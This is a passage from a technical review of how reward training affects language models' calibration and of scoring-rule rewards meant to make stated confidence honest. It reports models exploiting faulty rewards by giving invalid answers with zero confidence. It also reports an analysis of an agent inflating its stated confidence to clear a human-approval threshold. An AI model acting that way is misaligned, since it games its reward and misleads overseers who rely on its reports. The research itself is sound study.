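Reward training can make a model sound more confident without changing how often it gives each answer. Suppose a model can follow the same answer with "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 3". If the reward model gives a higher score to the version with "Confidence: 9", training makes that ending more common, whether or not the answer itself becomes more probable.

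In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this preference. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even if the response was the worse one in its RewardBench pair. When the worse response had a high confidence score and the better response a low one, the reward models gave the worse response the higher reward much more often.

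Leng and colleagues then compared language models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, SFT versions of Llama-3 8B and Tulu-2 7B gave a wide range of confidence scores. After training with PPO (a common RLHF algorithm) or DPO, the scores were mostly near the top of the scale. PPO generally raised the ECE of these stated scores across six datasets, but when Llama-3 8B answered without reasoning first, its ECE fell on two of them.

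The researchers tried two remedies. One further trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, this reduced the ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO. The other changes the reward to

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r is the response's score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This also lowered the ECE, but the formula is linear in s. A model that maximised it would state 1 whenever it expected an above-average score and 0 whenever it expected a below-average one. The improvement in ECE therefore doesn't come from a reward whose optimum is an honest probability.

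Confident wording doesn't always get the highest reward. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to compare plain answers with emphatic and hedged ones.

| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

This reward model strongly favoured plain statements over emphatic ones, although people relied on both about equally. Hedged statements scored lowest, so training on these scores would teach a model to leave out expressions of doubt more than to add expressions of certainty. Raising the temperature can improve the calibration of output probabilities, but *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that it did not remove language models' preference for emphatic phrases over hedges.

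### Recalibrating reward-trained models

Researchers can often correct a reward-trained model's output probabilities without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used, but the right temperature depends on the questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four open chat models, three of them trained with DPO. They deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, so the errors are not typical of chat models in general.

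The first three numeric columns in the table give the ECE for the top letter on multiple-choice questions. The "general" temperature was fitted on Alpaca, a dataset of general questions and instructions, and the "matched" temperature was fitted on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The last column gives the semantic calibration error on TriviaQA without any correction.

| Model | Uncorrected | General temperature | Matched temperature | TriviaQA answers |
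|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.074 |

A matched temperature worked well for all four models, but the general one made two of them worse. For the last column, Jin and colleagues sampled each model's answers to trivia questions and grouped them by meaning. Mistral 7B had by far the largest error on answer letters but a modest one on trivia, while Vicuna 7B had the smallest error on letters and the largest on trivia. A single ECE clearly cannot describe a chat model's calibration, though the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the method.

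Jin and colleagues' method fine-tunes the model while encouraging less concentrated outputs. With Alpaca as the training data, it reduced the ECE on multiple-choice questions for all four models, to between 0.038 and 0.105, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues avoid this by using the base model as a reference. They choose one temperature by combining two aims. When the base and post-trained models agree on an answer, the aim is to bring the post-trained model's outputs close to the base model's. When they disagree, the method gives more weight to matching how steadily confidence builds up through the layers.

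| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 23.8% | 5.2% |

Using the base model to fit the temperature worked nearly as well as using correct answers, which gave a calibration error of 1.5% for Llama and 2.3% for Qwen. The base model method requires access to a base model that is well calibrated on the questions.

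More flexible corrections can help when one temperature is not enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token and report calibration 10 to 50% better than earlier correction methods on three benchmarks. Sahoo used matrix scaling, which overfitted badly on CIFAR-100. With only four answer letters, it had just 20 parameters to fit to 200 questions. The ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 in the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 in the model it started from, so the reward-trained model was better calibrated after correction.

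These repairs work because the outputs of many reward-trained models still distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. Changing the temperature can make the outputs more or less extreme, but it cannot recover a distinction that training has erased. If a model gives 0.99 both to answers that are right 60% of the time and to answers that are right 95% of the time, any correction based on that output alone must give both groups the same corrected probability.

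### Reasoning models and hidden logits

When a model reasons before it answers, the output probability of the final answer token is a poor measure of confidence. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times and concludes B in 30 of them. In each of those 30, the output probability of the letter B may be 0.99 once the model has written that the answer must be B. That number reflects how predictable the letter is after the reasoning, not how often the model reaches B, which is 60% of the time and can't be determined from a single attempt.

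*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with RLVR as systematically overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLVR makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. RLVR usually trains reasoning along with the answer, and reasoning can make base models underconfident. To separate that effect from the effect of the reward, a fair comparison needs a baseline model that reasons in the same way before reward training.

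Researchers who can see only a model's text often ask it to state its confidence. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for four OpenAI reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. As a baseline, they replaced each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
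|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

The error fell sharply from o1 to o3, but o3 did not do significantly better than random numbers. Its confidence scores were spread almost evenly over the whole scale, which lowered their average on a test where most answers are wrong. The scores had no strong visible relation to which answers were right.

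On GSM8K, o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its average confidence was only 84% and its calibration error was 24%. Asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced the error to 9%, even though o3 didn't give the explanation. The prompt can therefore change stated confidence a lot without changing accuracy. The other three models stated an average confidence of 99% or 100%, with errors of 3 to 4%. Those low errors are weak evidence of good calibration, because a model that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4 percentage points on average. As models improve, easy benchmarks leave less room for overconfidence.

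These tests don't measure the effect of reward training because they include no earlier version of each model. To measure it, outsiders would need access to the model before and after that stage. To repeat the GPT-4 comparison exactly, they would also need the model's log-probabilities, which they can't get when a developer releases only text. Repeated sampling works with text alone, but Han and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100 times as much computation on difficult reasoning questions.

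Developers could make these measurements themselves, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

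## Can a reward be designed so that a model states honest probabilities?

A developer can reward honest probabilities by having the model write a probability beside its answer and scoring that number with a proper scoring rule. But the reward must not favour deliberately wrong answers just because the model can be sure they are wrong, and nothing else in the reward may favour high or low numbers. Even then, only the written number becomes a forecast. The model's probability of generating the answer remains part of its policy, unless the reward scores that probability directly.

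### Rewarding "I don't know"

The simplest way to express doubt is to decline to answer, but ordinary grading discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason language models keep making confident false statements. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

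They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Declining still earns zero, so answering is worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. (The paper lists 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long used similar penalties.

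Kalai and colleagues want the test to state the threshold in each question. A single model can then score best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above that threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does better under harsh penalties and a bold one under mild penalties, so developers would have to guess which kind to build. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to established benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while the main rankings still favour guessing.

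If the model follows the rule perfectly, an answer at a threshold of 0.75 shows only that the model's chance of being right is above 0.75. A user who wants the probability itself would have to repeat the question at many thresholds or ask the model to state it.

### A confidence beside the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

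c − (q − c)²,

which is the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

If the chosen answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. That expected reward is p², so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. If two candidate answers are right 60% and 30% of the time, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Stating a confidence of 0.9 in the better answer would lower its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.27.

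The RLCR reward can be derived from the penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a test draws the threshold t at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)), and treats a confidence of q as a decision to answer whenever t is below q. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one loses q², which are exactly the RLCR rewards. More generally, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging over the thresholds with any positive weights gives a reward under which honest confidence is best.

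### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Replacing the Brier score with another proper rule can make a deliberately wrong answer earn a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, because a model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 has made a perfect forecast. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under three reward functions.

| Chance that the answer is right | Minus Brier score only | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
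|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the Brier score alone, a nonsense answer with a stated probability of 0 scores better than any answer the model is less than certain of. Adding a point for correctness fixes this. With the log loss, one point isn't enough. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19 on average, while a surely wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 scores 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt scores better than a surely wrong answer only when its chance of being right is above about 0.648.

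They also give a general test. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, where f rises with q and g falls. Honesty is best if

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

for every p, because the expected reward then stops rising exactly at q = p. An honest report earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). The slope of this sum is f(p) − g(p), since the other terms cancel by the first condition. The likeliest answer is therefore always the best one if a correct answer never earns less than a wrong answer with the same confidence. The gap between f and g is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check there. Under RLCR both rewards are 0 at that point, which just passes. If the Brier score counts double, they are −1 and 0, which fails. Under the log loss, the reward for a correct answer falls without limit.

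Whether models exploit a faulty reward depends on how often they are unsure. In a toy task, Damani and colleagues showed a model up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and asked it to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. After training on correctness minus log loss, the model gave the invalid answer to nearly every question, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. When the Brier score replaced the log loss, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE 0.02. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, a model trained with the log loss did not fall back on invalid answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

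Tan and colleagues found the problem on realistic data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions after removing two of the supplied sources at random. Questions are harder when the removed sources contain relevant facts. The table gives the accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
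| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

When the reward subtracted twice the Brier score, the model kept most of its accuracy on easy questions but lost more than half of it on hard ones, because it had learned to write answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under this reward, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is positive only when p is above one half, so the reward contains a hidden threshold for declining to answer. A developer might want such a threshold, but not if they want the model's best guess on hard questions. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero both with the log loss and with twice the Brier score. When the log loss was scaled down to about a fifth, accuracy stayed close to the level reached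 by training on correctness alone.

Many rewards pass the test, but they differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. One gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047, whereas the Brier score penalizes both by 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that rewards with harsher penalties for overconfidence generally produced less overconfident models, as expected if training stops short of the optimum. But training with this reward also cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory the reward never favours a wrong answer.

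### RLCR in experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Some questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, while others lacked one or both, so that the model would have reason to be uncertain. They used no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a reward for correctness alone (RLVR), then trained a separate classifier to predict whether that copy's answers were right. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets.

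| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR gained almost as much accuracy as RLVR and reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. The RLCR model stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for RLVR, which is no better than chance. The RLVR model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for almost every answer.

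The RLVR model never practised stating a confidence, so part of this difference could come from the prompt. To test this, Damani and colleagues gave it the RLCR prompt, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty. Its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Another copy was trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error, which favours answering only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. When the researchers told this copy to answer everything and state a confidence, its ECE was 0.31, so learning when to decline at one threshold evidently taught it little about stating probabilities.

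The gains were smaller elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the Qwen2.5 model trained on HotpotQA answered only 12% correctly and had an ECE of 0.34. On mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, and their accuracy was nearly equal.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy in an independent comparison. They trained three models on mathematics and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks.

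| Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The proof for RLCR is about the best possible policy, so Llama's seven-point drop doesn't contradict it. Training can fall short of that policy, for example if learning to state confidence slows down learning to solve problems.

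Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. It adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and to the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This brought Qwen2.5's ECE down to 0.18 with an accuracy of 56.5%. However, the added penalties also make it best for the model to understate its confidence in the answer. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer is right with probability p, the best stated confidence is p / (1 + p(1 − p)), which is 0.58 when p is 0.7. The method may therefore help partly because this understatement offsets overconfidence that training has not yet removed.

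### Rewarding output probabilities directly

RLCR scores a number that the model writes, but a reward can also make the output probabilities themselves honest. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed list of options. It samples option a with probability π(a), and its reward is

c(a) − π(a),

where c(a) is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 earns only 0.1 when it samples A and is right, and loses 0.9 when it samples A and is wrong.

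As in REINFORCE, the average update is each reward times the slope of π(a), summed over the options:

Σ (c(a) − π(a)) × slope of π(a) = −½ × slope of Σ (π(a) − c(a))².

The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so training follows half the negative gradient of that score. *Narrow Decision Models* gives this derivation and credits the observation to the developer of eve-rlcd, an open-source model. The algorithm must treat the subtracted π(a) as a constant when it computes the update, as it does for any reward.

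If there are two options, A is right 70% of the time, and the model gives A probability π, the average push on A's logit advantage is 2π(1 − π)(0.7 − π). This raises π when it is below 0.7 and lowers it when it is above, whereas a reward for correctness alone always raises it. The push is weak when π is near 0 or 1. At π = 0.99 it is −0.006, compared with −0.29 for the log loss, so a model that starts out badly overconfident recovers slowly.

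Reward training can therefore optimise a proper score. The model's outputs are then forecasts, so when it has to answer, it should choose the option with the highest output instead of sampling.

*Narrow Decision Models* concerns small models that return a probability for each option without writing text. One use is to route court letters to the right department of a public legal office. If the office learns only whether the chosen department was right, not which department was correct, reward training is a natural choice. When the correct option is known, minimising the Brier score directly has the same optimum as reward training, without the noise from sampling. The paper does this and adds the log loss, which corrects confident mistakes more strongly. The company TypeSafe trains Jev, a commercial model of this kind, with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but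 has not published the method.

These models were overconfident even when trained directly with a proper loss. On new synthetic multiple-choice questions, the model in *Narrow Decision Models* had an average confidence of 0.865 but was right only 68% of the time. A fitted temperature reduced its ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 but worsened log loss on public datasets. Gan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their SanSi model, which passes its internal state through the same layers up to eight times and produces a forecast after each pass. Accuracy rose from 70.4% after three passes to 72.0% after eight, but calibration stopped improving after the third because confidence kept rising once the answers had settled.

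### An honest number and the probability of writing it

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model's written confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then writes a percentage. At that point the network gives a probability to each number token from 0 to 100. The loss averages the Brier scores of all these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

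Σ w(i) (c − i/100)²,

where w(i) is the probability of writing the number i, and c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

If the answer is right 70% of the time, the expected loss is 0.21, plus the squared difference between the model's average stated confidence and 0.7, plus the variance of its stated confidence. A model that writes 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3 has the right average, but its variance is 0.21, so its expected loss is 0.42. Always writing 70 reduces the expected loss to 0.21. Li and colleagues prove that the best policy always writes the number closest to the true chance of being right.

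The loss is linear in the weights w(i), like the expected reward of any policy, which explains why the probability concentrates on one number. RLCR has the same effect, because the expected reward of a response is highest for one answer and one number. A perfectly trained model that faces a question where A is right 70% of the time would produce these outputs:

| Output | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
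| Probability of answering A | 1 | A is the best answer to give |
| Number written | 0.7 | A is right in 70% of such cases |
| Probability of writing that number | 1 | 0.7 is the best number to write |

Someone who read the output probability of the token "70" instead of the text would find a value near 1, which has nothing to do with how reliable the answer is.

Real models are less concentrated. Damani and colleagues took fixed answers from an RLCR model, sampled 16 new analyses of each, and compared the resulting confidences. For most answers the confidences varied little, but they were rarely identical, and averaging them improved the Brier score slightly. Output probabilities that are too extreme to be well calibrated can also help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the RLVR model, the average output probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, but it ranked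 a correct answer above an incorrect one 72% of the time, slightly more often than RLCR's written confidence did.

Li and colleagues trained three chat models on HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets, four of which they had not used for training.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after | Average ECE before | Average ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
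| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |

All three models improved, but Qwen's error on HotpotQA remained very large even though its training questions came from that dataset. A training run can therefore end far from honest probabilities even when stating them would minimize the loss.

### Confidence in words

People usually express doubt with words such as "probably" rather than percentages. Kalai and colleagues point out that exact numbers can sound absurd, as in a claim to be 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. A model is linguistically calibrated if the confidence its wording conveys matches how often it is right.

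A scoring rule needs a number, so a developer has to decide how to convert words such as "probably" into probabilities. The developer can have a second model, the listener, read each response and estimate the chance that it is correct, then score that estimate. Suppose the listener assigns 0.8 to "probably" and 0.5 to "maybe". If an answer is right 70% of the time, "probably" adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score and "maybe" adds 0.04, so "probably" is the better word. This wording is honest only for readers who interpret it as the listener does. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 0.55 would underestimate the chance that the answer is right.

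The method LACIE also rewards a model according to how confident a listener finds its responses. Li and colleagues used LACIE as a baseline on Llama-3.1 8B, where it reduced the average ECE of stated percentages from 0.277 to 0.239. They also tested whether their own training on percentages carried over to words, by asking the models to label their confidence high, medium or low. These labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the baselines' labels did. Li and colleagues could not compute an ECE for the labels, because words like "medium" have no defined probability.

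### Side incentives

A proper score stops being proper when something else in the reward depends on the stated number. Suppose a reward model slightly prefers confident responses, as Leng and colleagues found, and adds kq to the reward for a stated confidence of q. Together with a negative Brier score, the expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + kq.

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is −2(q − p) + k, so the expected reward is highest at q = p + k/2. With k = 0.2, a model whose answer is right 70% of the time does best to state 0.8. A user who knew k could correct for this by subtracting 0.1 from every stated probability, but the correction would fail for answers with a true chance above 0.9, because the model would state 1 for all of them.

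Approval thresholds cause distortions that are harder to undo. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that may act without human approval only if it states a high enough confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and acting adds 0.04 to the agent's reward, on the same scale as the Brier score. If the true chance of success is p, reporting 0.8 instead raises the agent's expected Brier penalty by (0.8 − p)², which is less than 0.04 when p is between 0.6 and 0.8. The agent therefore reports exactly 0.8 for every task in that range. Because the reports are identical, no later correction can separate these tasks.

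Lovén and colleagues prove that any reward that varies with the report, when added to a strictly proper score, makes the total no longer strictly proper. It follows that an agent can't have all three of the following if some of its most valuable actions are less reliable than the threshold requires:

- It always chooses the most valuable action.
- It always states the true probability of success.
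- It always gets approval to act.

Under a sharp threshold, an agent can achieve any two of the three properties if each risky task has a safe alternative. It can ask for permission when unsure, exaggerate, or restrict itself to safe actions. Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, commitment and separation of roles, and both give up the third property. The threshold gives the model that states the probabilities no reason to exaggerate if that model gains nothing from approval.

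The theorem requires the true probability for each individual task, which is stricter than calibration. Suppose half of an agent's tasks succeed 60% of the time and the other half always succeed. An agent that states 0.8 for every task is perfectly calibrated, but the approval threshold no longer screens out any of its tasks. Measuring only the ECE would not reveal this problem. Even when exaggeration affects calibration, detecting it takes many outcomes. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so it is on the order of 100 for an exaggeration of 0.1 and 10,000 for one of 0.01.

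These results don't rule out RLCR, because its extra point depends on whether the answer is correct, not on the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues' conditions also allow the bonus for a correct answer to vary with confidence, as long as the reward for a wrong answer varies to balance it.

### Several answers with a probability each

An honest confidence in one answer doesn't give the probabilities of the others. A doctor who reads "appendicitis, 0.6" doesn't learn whether the remaining 0.4 belongs to a kidney stone. Puri and colleagues therefore extended RLCR to responses that list several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average Brier score of the confidences. On questions with a single correct answer, a further reward encourages confidences that sum to at most one, so the list describes part of a probability distribution.

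They trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers at once and compared it with three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Dataset | Correct answers per three, RLCR | Correct answers per three, list | First answer correct, RLCR | First answer correct, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
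| Programming (MBPP) | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

Lists contained more correct answers on all three datasets. For diagnosis, the lists also used 510 tokens instead of 1,378, but their first diagnosis was right less often. A user who will act on one answer may prefer the ordinary model, while one deciding which tests to order may prefer the list.

The diagnosis data include a reference list of plausible conditions for each patient, and any condition on it counts as correct. A confidence of 0.4 for tuberculosis therefore means a 40% chance that tuberculosis is on the list. The chance that the patient has tuberculosis could be much lower. Because several conditions can be on the list, honest confidences for three diagnoses can add up to more than one.

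A model's confidences can also be inconsistent across samples. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question from an RLCR model, averaged the confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The totals were close to one on HotpotQA but often exceeded one on other datasets, which means the model gave too much confidence to answers that could not all be right.

### Training on real-world forecasts

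Scoring-rule rewards suit questions about real events, such as whether a bill will pass by June. Once the event is settled, the developer scores the model's stated probability against the outcome. The model doesn't choose which event to forecast, so it can't improve its score by switching to an easier one. The reward therefore needs no extra point for correctness, and even the log loss gives the model no reason to answer badly. If the developer uses questions that have already been settled, the forecast also can't influence the event, but the model's pretraining text must not reveal the outcome.

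GRPO, a common training algorithm, can still remove the scoring rule's incentive to state honest probabilities, because its standard form subtracts the average score and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model states 0.7 in one attempt and 0.9 in another. The table shows the Brier-score reward for the 0.9 forecast after each step.

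| Outcome | Chance | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training favours the honest forecast of 0.7. The division makes the large loss from a confident mistake count no more than the small gain from a confident success, so training favours 0.9 and keeps pushing the forecast towards 1. The same happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together. Bereket and Leskovec reported this overconfidence in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) and found that removing the division fixed it.

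Turtel, Franklin and colleagues also removed this division from GRPO in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on settled prediction-market questions. Their best model, trained with a different algorithm that also lacks the division, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on the Brier score and was better calibrated. Damani and colleagues followed them in leaving out the division when training RLCR, and Tan and colleagues did the same in their experiments.

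## Should a model's logits be read as its beliefs or as its policy?

When software samples from a model's outputs, those outputs are a policy, whatever training produced them, because they determine how often the model will write each token. Reading them as beliefs requires further evidence. For a base model, the log loss provides some evidence, at least for beliefs about text. Reward training removes that evidence, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

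### The argument over GPT-4

OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter guessed that RLHF was inadvertently training the model to lie. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed. If a model thinks A is 80% likely and B 20% likely, users generally want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answer B in one conversation out of five. A model that does this puts nearly all its output probability on A, so a plot of its outputs shows poor calibration even if the model lost no knowledge in post-training.

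Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting, at first thought the plots showed that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster, and credits Christiano's comments with clearing up the confusion. In Laird's example, a chatbot asked how likely a human is to set foot on Mars by 2030 might reply "90%" while giving that reply an output probability of 80%. OpenAI plotted the output probabilities of answer letters, so the plots don't show what percentages GPT-4 would write.

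Another commenter accepted that users might get calibrated probabilities by asking the model for them, but still saw value in logits that are directly trained to be calibrated. Pretraining tests a base model's outputs on every token of its training text, and a user can read those outputs without relying on the model's description of itself. On a yes-or-no question, a reward for accuracy alone makes it best to answer yes every time when yes is more likely to be correct. The commenter was therefore wrong to argue that the probability of answering yes should match the probability that yes is correct unless training rewards something besides accuracy, but this mistake doesn't affect the value of calibrated logits.

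In *AI 4 Introducing GPT-4* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz imagined an interface that colours each claim by the model's confidence, so that readers know what to check. He also suggested having the RLHF model write candidate answers and the base model estimate how likely each one is to be correct. That estimate would have to come from something like Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false test, because the probability that the base model assigns to an answer's text also depends on its wording.

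In Christiano's argument, the best policy would put all its probability on one letter. But GPT-4's probabilities after post-training still covered a wide range, and one commenter asked why they were much less accurate between 60% and 90% than between 10% and 40%. Mowshowitz thought the curve resembled human judgment, since people tend to think in rough categories such as "highly unlikely", "50-50" and "probably".

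Incomplete sharpening could produce some of this asymmetry without any human influence. Suppose the true chances of four letters are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training sharpens the outputs as a temperature of 0.4 would. The outputs become 0.59, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.02. The 0.59 is 19 percentage points too high, while the 0.29 is 1 point too low and the 0.10 is 10 points too low. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence that human raters passed on their miscalibration.

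### Asking the model instead

If reward training changed GPT-4's policy but not its beliefs, asking in a different way should recover some of its uncertainty. *Just Ask for Calibration* tested this on five chat models, using 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). It compared two measures of confidence. The first was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common answer, and the second was a probability that the model was asked to write beside its answer. Some prompts asked for four guesses with a probability each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest.

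The table gives the results for science questions. The last two columns show selective accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over different cut-offs. Higher is better.

| Model | ECE, share of samples | ECE, one stated guess | ECE, four stated guesses | Selective accuracy, share of samples | Selective accuracy, four stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
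| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
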